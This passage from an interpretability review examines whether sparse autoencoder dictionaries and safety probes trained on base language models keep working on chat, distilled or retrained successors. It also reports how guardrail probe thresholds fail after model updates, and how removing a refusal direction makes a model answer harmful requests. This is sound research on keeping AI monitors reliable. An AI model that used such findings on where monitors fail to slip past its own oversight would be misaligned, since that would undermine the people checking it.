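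How well a base-model dictionary transfers can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared dictionaries trained on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, and found that they worked almost equally well in the instruction-tuned model except at the deepest layer.

### Outlier tokens and the failure on Gemma v1

The figures for Mistral and Qwen exclude a few tokens whose activation vectors are far longer than the rest. In Mistral's chat model, these outliers make up about 0.2% of tokens, and nearly all are newlines or the marker that opens a text. A dictionary trained on one model reconstructs the other model's outliers very badly. When Kissane and colleagues included the outliers, the base dictionary's mean squared error on the chat model rose from 1,327 to 724,350 and its explained variance fell from 60.9% to 32.2%, but loss recovered hardly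 changed, at 98.38%.

Outliers can also make a dictionary look better than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that very large values in a few coordinates can put up to 99.9% of a model's activation variance along a single direction. A dictionary that reproduces this direction explains most of the variance even if it reconstructs everything else poorly. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

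Kissane and colleagues corrected for the outliers by continuing to train the Mistral base dictionary on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, compared with 800 million for a dictionary trained from scratch. With the outliers included, explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, close to the chat dictionary's 69.4%, and the number of active features per token fell from 170 to 86. For Qwen, training on 2.5 million tokens raised explained variance from −160% to 74%.

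This repair is a direct alternative to rotation. It needs no paired data, and because training starts from the old dictionary, the new feature 4,211 starts as the old feature 4,211. But nothing in the training prevents a feature's meaning from changing, and Kissane and colleagues didn't test whether the adjusted features were as interpretable as those of a new dictionary, so the old labels would need checking.

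Transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B even without the outliers. On the chat model, the base dictionary recovered only 25% of the loss, had an explained variance of −1,499%, and activated 219 features per token, compared with 39 on the base model. The chat dictionary did even worse on the base model, raising the loss to 98.30, compared with 12.45 when zeros replace the activations. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to an unusually large difference between the two models' weights. They did not try to repair this dictionary.

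### Fine-tunes for code and mathematics

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on two models fine-tuned for tasks other than chat. One was a version of Gemma-2b (the same model as Gemma v1 2B) fine-tuned on Python code, and the other was MetaMath, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems. They used existing sparse autoencoders for the two base models, at layer 6 for Gemma and layer 8 for Mistral.

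| Measure | Gemma-2b to Python model | Mistral-7B to MetaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between the two models' activations | 0.669 | 0.965 |
| Loss added by the dictionary, base model | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Loss added by the dictionary, fine-tuned model | 4.21 | 0.16 |
| Explained variance, base model | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Explained variance, fine-tuned model | −10.27 | 0.58 |
| Average correlation of a feature's strengths in the two models | 0.39 | 0.958 |

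The last row shows whether features respond to the same text in both models, which they must do for their labels to carry over. The other scores don't measure this. Kutsyk and colleagues sampled 1,000 features that were neither very rare nor very common, ran the same tokens through both models, and correlated each feature's activations between the two. In the Mistral pair, most features responded to the same text in both models. In the Gemma pair, only about 10% of features had a correlation above 0.8, and Kutsyk and colleagues warn that even those could be noise.

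The Python model is at least two training stages from base Gemma, because its developer started from the chat version. The base dictionary had already failed on that version, so the Gemma result doesn't show that training on code breaks a dictionary. All the measurements also used the kind of general text on which the dictionaries had been trained, so how well the Mistral dictionary works on mathematics, which is what someone would use MetaMath for, remains untested.

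In a comment on the study, a former Google employee guessed that the Gemma models differ so much because Google may have trained the base and chat versions separately to imitate two different larger models (distillation). The commenter offered no direct evidence. The average cosine of 0.669 would then mean that the two versions started from similar weights, since unrelated models should have a cosine near zero. If the guess is right, Gemma's chat version is not an ordinary successor to the base version, and the failure has little bearing on ordinary fine-tuning.

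Kutsyk and colleagues also point out that testing with only one dictionary can't show why a feature has stopped responding as it did. Either the model no longer represents the concept or it represents it along a different direction, and the old dictionary gives the same poor result in both cases.

### Feature drift

The two studies discussed so far suggest that dictionaries transfer because fine-tuning hardly changes the activations. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because the base model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning but fire on different text or with different strength.

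They studied six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 at 3 and 7 billion. For each base model, they trained dictionaries of 65,536 features at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth, using 2 billion tokens of general text. Each dictionary activates exactly 100 features per token. They then changed the text and the model one at a time:

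- Moving from general text to chat conversations, still on the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%.
- Moving from the base model to the chat model, on the same conversations, added another 2% to 3%.

The total is 7% to 8%, and most of it comes from the change of text. The base dictionaries did about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models and on conversations, even though the latter had only a quarter as much training text.

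The two Qwen models showed almost no deterioration. Galichin and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen's base models were already trained on many conversations. Delisle and Tan's results point to another possible reason, at least for the 7-billion-parameter model. Over 99% of the variance in its activations at a middle layer lies along one direction, even when the first token is excluded, so a dictionary could get much worse at reconstructing the rest with little effect on its overall score.

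To test whether similar activations explain the transfer, Galichin and colleagues ran the same 10 million tokens of general text through both models in each pair and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens they computed two measures. The first is

explained ratio = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²,

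with both squared distances averaged over tokens. A value below 1 means that the dictionary's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The second, the intersection ratio, is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each model activates 100 features per token, so the two share about 18 features at a ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5.

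The base dictionary therefore describes these chat activations fairly well, but with a largely different set of features. However, an explained ratio below 1 is easy to achieve. When two vectors have a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is at least 19% of the chat activation's squared length, so any dictionary with a smaller error gets a ratio below 1. The intersection ratio also lacks a baseline. Galichin and colleagues chose the tokens on which the models differed most, where some change of features is inevitable, and the ratio counts a barely active feature as much as a strong one. These low ratios are compatible with the high correlations Kutsyk and colleagues found for Mistral, because those correlations cover all tokens and depend mostly on strong activations.

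### Old features in a new role: refusal

Galichin and colleagues also studied the refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour that chat training adds. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they computed the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Earlier research had found that this direction controls refusal. They chose the 64 features of the base dictionary that responded most selectively to harmful instructions in the chat model, and combined their decoder directions to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible. For comparison, they did the same with the 64 features that were most selective in the base model.

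| Measure | Features chosen on the chat model | Features chosen on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share of responses to harmful requests that stay safe when the direction is removed | about 0.1 | about 0.7 |
| Share of harmless requests refused when the direction is added | about 0.5 | below 0.05 |

Only five features appear in both sets. So the base dictionary already contained directions that can control refusal, but different features responded to harmful requests before chat training. If a feature did not activate on such requests in the base model, its base-model label would not mention them, and anyone relying on that label would misread the chat model.

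This is good evidence that fine-tuning reuses old directions, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also adds new ones. The 64 chat features leave about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. Some of the difference between the two sets may come from the prompts, since the chat model received its usual conversation format and the base model received a plainer one.

In other kinds of model, a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model may not work after fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning of CLIP, which matches images with text, changed the basis of the representation as well as how strongly features activate.

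### How similar activations can hide different features

In Galichin and colleagues' test, the paired activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for more than four-fifths of tokens. This similarity could explain much of the average score, with drift concentrated in the remaining tokens. But even a very high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that the same features fire.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and kept the original model's dictionary fixed. For three of the tasks, the table gives cosines between the models before and after training on 2,000 examples. The codes are the lists of feature strengths from a dictionary of 262,000 features.

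| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Codes, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

A large component shared by two activations can keep their cosine similarity high even when a feature switches off. Suppose a token's activation is (10, 1) before fine-tuning and (10, −1) after. The cosine similarity between them is 0.98. But a feature whose strength equals the second coordinate, with negative values set to zero, drops from 1 to 0.

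A drop in cosine similarity between the codes can also overstate the change in meaning. A large dictionary may hold several features for nearly the same concept, and a small shift can turn one off and another on. The codes then differ even though the two features' labels have nearly the same meaning. Chopra found the same decline with dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features, so the decline doesn't depend on using the largest dictionary.

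### What the scores can miss

Loss recovered and explained variance are averages over tokens, so they give little weight to rare features. Suppose a feature matters on one token in 10,000, and losing it adds 5 to the loss on that token. The average loss rises by 0.0005, far less than the 0.02 difference between Mistral's two dictionaries. If the feature detects requests for help with a weapon, a developer could lose it without seeing the score change.

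A good reconstruction score doesn't show that the features mean anything, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested dictionaries whose decoder directions stayed close to random starting values. The model predicted text from their reconstructions as well as it did from those of fully trained dictionaries, and sometimes better. Reconstruction requires only that the active directions add up to roughly the right vector, and many combinations can do that.

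A developer has to examine a feature itself to find out whether its label still applies. Comparing activation strengths on the same tokens in both models, as Kutsyk and colleagues did, identifies features whose behaviour has changed. Reading the texts that now activate those features shows what they respond to. There may be few enough of them to make this practical. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and found the changes concentrated in a small subset of one dictionary's features.

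### What a rotation could add

For an ordinary chat model, a rotation can improve the usual scores only slightly. On Mistral, the base dictionary is worse than the chat model's own by 0.02 in loss and about 8 percentage points in explained variance. In Galichin and colleagues' tests, most of the deterioration came from the change of text. A rotation can't undo that, because the dictionary does worse on conversations even in the base model. A rotation also can't shorten an outlier activation or supply missing features. Researchers can look for new concepts directly with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models, but the crosscoders' training loss can make a shared concept appear new, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

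A rotation could help where fine-tuning has changed a concept's direction but not its role. After the rotation, the old feature would respond to its original text again. This would also help with the ambiguity that Kutsyk and colleagues describe. If a feature's old pattern of responses returns on text that wasn't used to fit the rotation, the concept has probably moved rather than disappeared.

The Gemma v1 pair has the most room for improvement, but the evidence that a rotation would work is mixed. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared dictionaries for the base and chat versions, keeping about half of the matched feature pairs. The two sets of features had a similarity of 0.84 on a measure that allows for linear maps between them, compared with 0.008 for random pairings. They scored only 0.25 on a measure that compares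 the relations among features within each dictionary. A rotation preserves those relations, so a map that can also stretch might fit better.

Rotation could also hide a real change in what the model computes, because the Procrustes fit can't distinguish such a change from a rotated coordinate system. If chat training has made certain features respond to harmful requests, a map fitted on many such requests might partly undo that response in the dictionary's output. Fitting on ordinary text would reduce this risk.

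No published study appears to have tested a rotated dictionary on a base and chat pair. McCann tested rotated dictionaries between separate training runs. The closest result for a fine-tuned model is Sweeney's, where rotating a Qwen base dictionary made it worse at reconstructing the mathematics model's activations. A useful test on a chat model would compare the unchanged dictionary, a rotated one and one trained further on a few million tokens, all on held-out conversations. It would also need to report how individual features respond, because the average scores leave so little room for the three to differ.

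## Base-model probes applied unchanged to later models

A probe should be easier to reuse than a dictionary because it depends on one direction in the activations instead of thousands. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied each probe, without refitting, to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek's larger R1 model.

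Distillation changes a model enough to make reusing the base model's probes a meaningful test. On the same prompts, the distilled models' activations had average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 with the base models'. Models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone stayed at 0.9998 or above, so Tsatsos left them out of the main comparison.

### The ranking holds in eight successors

The training data came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, with alarming words in both categories. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but the same question about a person is not. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing one or two kinds of safe prompt and their unsafe counterparts. Tsatsos then trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, holding out each group in turn, so the test prompts were always of kinds absent from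 the probe's training data.

The table gives the change in AUC when the base model's probe is applied unchanged to a successor. The angle is between the two models' safety directions. A model's safety direction is its average activation on unsafe prompts minus its average on safe ones.

| Base model | AUC on the base | Change, distilled | Angle, distilled | Change, chat | Angle, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
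| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The directions turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC hardly changed, and the size of the turn didn't predict the change in AUC. With only 450 prompts, a small drop could have gone unnoticed. The interval for the distilled mathematics model's change in AUC extends down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow because the eight rounds share most of their training prompts.

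A second test compared 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful with 655 toxic ones, all from OR-Bench, a separate collection. The AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.042 on the distilled models and by +0.011 to +0.053 on the chat models. The largest loss, −0.015 for the distilled Qwen2.5-32B, was the only one that sampling error can't easily explain.

A rotation could have improved these results only slightly. If a probe trained on the successor sets the upper limit, a perfect map could have raised the XSTest AUC by only 0.006 to 0.033. However, Duan found that fine-tuning with small adapters often makes frozen probes fail.

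### Why a turn of 35 degrees costs so little

Suppose that in the successor, the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two Gaussian clouds. Both have the same spread σ in every direction, and their means are a distance δ apart. The best probe for these clouds points along the line between the means. Its average scores for the two classes differ by δ, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of σ, so the class separation is

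d′ = δ/σ.

Now take an old probe whose weight vector, scaled to length one, makes an angle θ with that line. Only the part of the line that runs along the weights affects the score, so the gap between the average scores shrinks to δ cos θ. The spread is still σ, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The old probe's separation is therefore

(δ cos θ)/σ = d′ cos θ,

which is a share cos θ of what the successor's own probe achieves. At 35 degrees the share is 82%.

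To compare this with measurements, Tsatsos converted AUC into separation. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe score has mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2, so

AUC = Φ(d′/√2), and d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The predicted AUCs below come from applying cos θ to the separation of each distilled model's own probe.

| Distilled successor of | cos θ | Share kept | Predicted AUC | Measured AUC | AUC on the base |
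|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.833 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.886 | 0.897 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.889 | 0.903 | 0.899 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.932 | 0.942 | 0.931 |

For the largest model, the prediction is no loss, because cos θ is a share of the separation available in the successor, and the successors were easier to separate than their base models. In all eight cases, a probe trained on the successor scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base model's probe did on the base model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar gain for probes that detect true statements in OLMo-3, where post-training lowered the error at every amount of labelled data.

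The old probes also kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than cos θ in all four families. The evidence is weak because three of the four individual intervals include no difference, and on the chat models the share was above cos θ in two families and below it in the other two.

A possible reason is that much of the movement was perpendicular to the probe's weights w. If an activation y moves by a vector v, the probe's score y·w + b changes by v·w, which is zero when v is perpendicular to w. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) uses the term "probe-invisible subspace" for the directions that no probe in a given set responds to. For one probe on a 4,096-dimensional stream, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions.

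How well the old probe does relative to the successor's own probe depends on the spread within each class as well as on the angle θ. Suppose the class means in the successor differ by 2 along the old weights and by 1.2 in a perpendicular direction, so that θ is 31 degrees and cos θ is 0.86. If the spread is 1 in both directions, the successor's own probe can use both differences and reaches a separation of √(2² + 1.2²) = 2.33. The old probe reaches 2, or 86% of that. If the spread in the perpendicular direction is 3 instead, the difference there is of little use to any probe. The successor's own probe then reaches only √(2² + 0.4²) = 2.04, and the old probe reaches 98% of that.

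A dictionary is far less protected than a probe against shifts in the model's activations. It has tens of thousands of encoder directions in a few thousand dimensions, so almost any shift changes the input to some features. Even if a probe works perfectly on a later model, the dictionary labels may still need to be checked.

### The angle is not a fitted rotation

In the example just given, the safety direction turned by 31 degrees because the successor gained a class difference along a second direction. Everything else stayed in place, so the representation as a whole did not rotate. Stretching some directions more than others would also turn the safety direction.

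Even if the whole space had rotated, we could infer very little about the rotation from the angle. Matching one direction to another leaves the mapping of all the perpendicular directions undetermined, while a Procrustes fit has to map every direction at once. Tsatsos didn't fit such a map, and the 450 XSTest prompts, with one averaged activation each, could determine at most 449 of its directions.

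The study does show that the turn isn't specific to harmfulness. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five covered every possible split of the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three separated prompts by length, by whether they began with "How", and by whether they contained a capitalised word after the first.

Under distillation, the safety direction turned slightly more than the directions from all 35 splits in three families, and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The prompt-length direction turned more than the safety direction in every family. Correcting for sampling noise changed the cosines by no more than 0.03, so the small number of prompts does not fully explain the turns. A general rotation could explain them, but so could each direction gaining its own new component.

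### What the probes were reading

A probe might detect harmful requests from their vocabulary alone. To check this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on only the text of the prompts. The best one, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. The base models' probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 and beat it in every held-out group.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, where the classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. For Llama-3.1-8B the difference was 0.03. This suggests the probes respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful.

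At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that only sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those prompts. The label "harmful request" overstated what the probes detected on the base models, and this error carried over to the distilled models.

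### The threshold can fail while the ranking holds

The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't reflect the rise in false alarms on the distilled models. A modest shift in the scores can cause such a rise. If a threshold flags 1% of benign prompts and their scores are normally distributed, raising every score by one standard deviation makes it flag 9%.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts and kept them fixed through 16 public model updates. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests that started from base models and used raw prompts. In the other nine, mostly updates between post-trained models, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The prompt format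 also differed between the two groups, so we can't tell how much the kind of update matters.

False alarms rose most between Mistral-7B's base model and its chat version, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. An update from one Mistral chat model to the next instead made the probe miss more harmful prompts. It caught 36.5% of them, down from 73.8%, though the AUC was still 0.973.

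Activation movement that is nearly perpendicular to a probe's weights can still shift the probe's scores if it is large enough. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on safety data and found that the average benign activation moved 51 units, with each coordinate measured in standard deviations. The movement's cosine with the probe's direction was only 0.04, but this still meant a shift of about 2 units along that direction, and the probe flagged 27 percentage points more of the harmful prompts. After 25 steps on general instructions, the average benign activation moved 29 units, with almost no movement along the probe's direction, and the probe flagged 4 points more.

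A developer can correct the false-alarm rate by running stored benign prompts through the successor and setting the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 prompts, this brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests that started from base models. The method requires no new labels, but the prompts have to resemble the benign traffic the probe will be used on. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous 2026 submission, *The base case*, in which prompts from a different population left the rate off target.

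Setting a new threshold after the update doesn't restore the old detection rate. On Mistral-7B, the probe detected 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% after it with the old threshold, and 35.1% after it with the new one. The apparent improvement came from flagging more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones.

Rotating the activations does not remove the need to reset the threshold. When Shire and Kim used a Procrustes fit to map the updated model's activations back and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 13 of 27 tests. A threshold set on one dataset can also fail on another. Tsatsos chose thresholds at which the probes caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but with the same thresholds and base models, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

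### Probes on the text and probes on the answer

The probes discussed so far read activations averaged over the words of the request, but a model's answer comes from the last position of the prompt, which may follow a question about the text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared the averaged activations with those at the last position in six base models and their post-trained versions: Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B.

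The task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Each prompt presented one of 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments or 238 textbook summaries, then asked who had written it. At every layer, Laubrock trained a probe on each version of a model and tested it on the other, measuring how much d′ fell compared with a probe trained and tested on the same version. Each version's activations were standardised with its own means and standard deviations, which already removes a simple shift between versions.

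At the text positions, the average loss was at most 0.15 at every depth. Many of these probes scored the maximum the test allowed, so small losses could have gone undetected. The chat messages were harder, and even there the largest loss was 0.16.

At the last position, the loss in d′ grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. A drop in d′ from 2 to 1 lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.76. In four of the six families, even probes trained on the post-trained model did worse there than base-model probes did on the base model, on at least one set of texts. A rotation couldn't recover that part of the loss, because the information is harder to read linearly in any coordinates. A rotation might recover some of the rest, but Laubrock didn't fit one.

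A probe for a property of the input is therefore safer to reuse at the input's own tokens than at the last position, where post-training changes more. A probe for the model's upcoming answer has to read that last position. Using a direction to control a model is a separate problem. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar added a probe direction for cognitive biases to the activations of chat models. The method controlled an instruction-tuned model but didn't transfer cleanly to its distilled counterpart.

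### When the label was wrong from the start

Laubrock also found probes whose labels failed without any change of model. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, a probe trained on the newspaper segments tended to give human chat messages higher "AI-written" scores than AI ones, with a d′ of about −0.5. The probe had learned the marks of AI writing in news, some of which are marks of human writing in chats.

Laubrock's truth probes had a similar fault. Trained on simple statements about which country a city is in, they separated true from false almost perfectly. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the probes for the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models scored false statements higher than true ones, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43. They had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not".

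After supervised fine-tuning, new probes trained on the same simple statements ordered negated statements correctly, with d′ values of 0.69 and 3.05. The same examples and label had therefore produced probes for a different concept in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. Testing a transferred probe only on simple statements would not have revealed this difference.

Before reusing a probe's label, a developer should test the original probe on the original model with prompts from another source, and compare its results with those of a text-only classifier. If those tests support the label, the developer can use a few hundred labelled prompts to check whether the probe's ranking holds on the successor at the position where the probe will be applied, and use stored benign prompts to reset the threshold.

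## One rotation between Pythia training runs and checkpoints

Dictionaries are a harder test of a fitted rotation than probes. McCann ran the most direct version of this test, on models that shared an architecture and training data but started from different random weights. McCann's "rotation hypothesis" is that such models compute the same function and differ only by a rotation of the residual stream. If so, one Procrustes fit should make a dictionary from one model work on any of the others.

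### Two sizes of model

The smaller model is a toy transformer with two layers, a 64-dimensional residual stream and about 104,000 parameters. It takes strings of three kinds of bracket and outputs, at every position, the current bracket, the nesting depth and whether the string is still valid. McCann trained five copies with the same frozen input and output weights, and five more that shared no weights. The larger model is Pythia-70m, which has six layers and 512 dimensions. The research group EleutherAI has published nine separate training runs of it.

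McCann trained dictionaries with eight features per dimension, or 512 for the toy model and 4,096 for Pythia. McCann then used each dictionary to reconstruct another run's activations on the same text, first without alignment and then after a Procrustes fit.

| Models | EV, dictionary unchanged | EV after rotation | Distance of the rotation from the identity | Distance expected for a random rotation |
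|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, shared input and output weights | below 0 | 0.976 to 0.990 | 9.4 to 10.7 | 11.31 |
| Toy, no shared weights | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 11.31 |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 31.99 on average | 32.00 |

The ranges cover different points in the residual stream and exclude the toy model's shared input. On Pythia, the unchanged dictionary's average EV was negative from layer 2 onwards (counting from zero). Rotation worked best in the middle layers and worst at the input to the first layer, where the activations vary along few directions.

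McCann appears to have fitted and tested each rotation on the same tokens. This probably makes little difference to the results. By the earlier formula for noise in two brains, a rotation fitted to pure noise with 512 dimensions and 65,536 tokens would produce a correlation of only about 0.08, or somewhat more because neighbouring tokens resemble each other.

### How the weights absorb a rotation

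A few lines of algebra confirm the rotational symmetry described at the start. To turn every residual vector y into yQ, we first multiply every token's embedding by Q, since the stream starts there. Each attention or feed-forward layer divides the vector by its length to get n, multiplies n by an input matrix A, computes some function g of the result, multiplies that by an output matrix B, and adds it to the stream:

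y + g(nA)B.

Now replace A with Q'A and B with BQ. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so the layer receives nQ, and nQQ'A = nA. Everything inside the layer is then the same as before, and the stream becomes

yQ + g(nA)BQ = (y + g(nA)B)Q,

which is the old stream rotated. The matrix that turns the final vector into token scores needs the same change as A, and the predictions come out as before. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) works through the proof for attention's separate query, key and value matrices.

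Pythia uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean and so removes whatever lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). An arbitrary rotation moves that direction, so rotating a vector, applying LayerNorm and rotating back gives a different result from applying LayerNorm alone. *KroQuant* (2026) measured the difference on random 64-dimensional vectors. The largest error was 0.92 with LayerNorm and 0.0000017 with RMSNorm, which only divides by the length. Pythia is therefore exactly symmetric only under rotations that keep this direction in place, unless someone first moves the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. This restriction hardly affects McCann's measurements, because it concerns only one direction in 512.

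This symmetry gives a reason, even without an experiment, to expect random rotations between runs. Initial weights usually come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, so a starting network and its rotated copies are equally likely. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) explains that under plain gradient descent, a network and its rotated copy give identical outputs throughout training if they see the same data in the same order. All rotated versions of the finished network would then be equally likely, so two runs that had learned the same function would differ by a uniformly random rotation.

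Developers usually train transformers with Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately and so breaks this argument. According to *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), reordering coordinates or flipping their signs does not affect Adam's training, but general rotations can. In one matrix-fitting problem, a general rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), transformers trained with Adam in rotated coordinates did worse than in their ordinary coordinates, while ResNet-50, an image network, did about as well.

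Adam may therefore favour particular axes. If it did so strongly in both runs, the map between them would be close to a reordering of the coordinates with some signs flipped. McCann found little sign of this in Pythia. The nearest reordering was 29.6 from the fitted rotation, while the identity was 32.0 from it. The nearest reordering to a random rotation would be about as close.

### What the eigenvalue test can rule out

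McCann makes a stronger claim, that the fitted rotations are uniformly random, and cites their distance from the identity and their eigenvalues as evidence. A rotation's eigenvalues lie on a circle, and their angles show how far it turns vectors within each of a set of perpendicular planes. For a random rotation in many dimensions, the eigenvalues are spread almost evenly around the circle. McCann pooled 28,672 eigenvalues from 56 fits and compared them with those of simulated random rotations using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The difference was not significant (p = 1.000).

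Many rotations that aren't random would also pass. The matrix that moves every coordinate along by one place and the last coordinate to the front has eigenvalues spaced evenly around the circle. Its diagonal entries are all zero, so it lies exactly 32 from the identity in 512 dimensions. The search for the nearest reordering would detect this matrix, because it is itself a reordering. But the same operation carried out in another set of perpendicular axes has the same eigenvalues, which show how far a rotation turns things but not which directions it turns. It also lies the same distance from the identity, and will generally not be close to any reordering of the original coordinates.

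The p-value is also misleading. The test assumes independent data points, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation tend to be more evenly spaced than independent points. If the assumption held, p-values from correct matches would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. McCann ran the test separately on all 56 rotations, and every p-value was about 1.

The Procrustes fit arbitrarily maps any directions that the data don't determine, so it can produce a random-looking rotation even from data with no information. If two sets of activations were unrelated noise, the fitted rotation would also lie about 32 from the identity.

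McCann's toy model seems to show this effect. McCann compared its activations at steps 30,000 and 58,000 of one run and concluded that the coordinates drift most at the input, where the fitted rotation was 10.4 from the identity, nearly as far as a random rotation. But the unchanged dictionary still had an EV of at least 0.90 there. The input vectors are made from nine meaningful tokens and a six-dimensional position code, so they vary along at most 15 of the 64 directions. If ten directions stayed exactly in place and the fit mapped the other 54 at random, the distance would be √(128 − 20) = 10.4. The apparent drift could therefore come mostly from directions the model doesn't use at the input.

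The measurements rule out a large group of directions that stay fixed across all the Pythia runs, unless other directions reversed and cancelled them out. Each fixed direction would add 1 to the trace of the fitted rotation, and the average trace was only about 0.3.

### High explained variance without matching features

One of McCann's controls shows that a high EV can mean little. McCann gave the toy model's dictionary random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the EV was 0.94 to 0.98. The activations of other runs scored only slightly higher after rotation, at 0.976 to 0.990. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct almost any vectors with the right mean and covariance, whatever they represent.

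As explained in the discussion of unpaired data, a huge number of wrong rotations also match the covariance exactly, and they would probably score about as well as the noise did. McCann reports no noise control for Pythia, but the results for the unchanged dictionaries also cast doubt on whether a high EV shows that a rotation is correct. At one early point in the stream, these dictionaries had an average EV of 0.75 on other runs, even though the fitted rotations at every point were about as far from the identity as random ones.

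Some of the improvement after rotation may also come from correcting the means. The Procrustes fit uses centred activations, whereas the unchanged dictionary adds back the mean of the wrong model. If the two means were at right angles and each had a squared length equal to the total variance, a dictionary that always returned its own model's mean would have a squared error of three times the variance. Its EV would be −2, close to Pythia's worst score of −2.11. Correcting the means without rotating would show how much of the recovery is due to the rotation, but McCann doesn't report this control.

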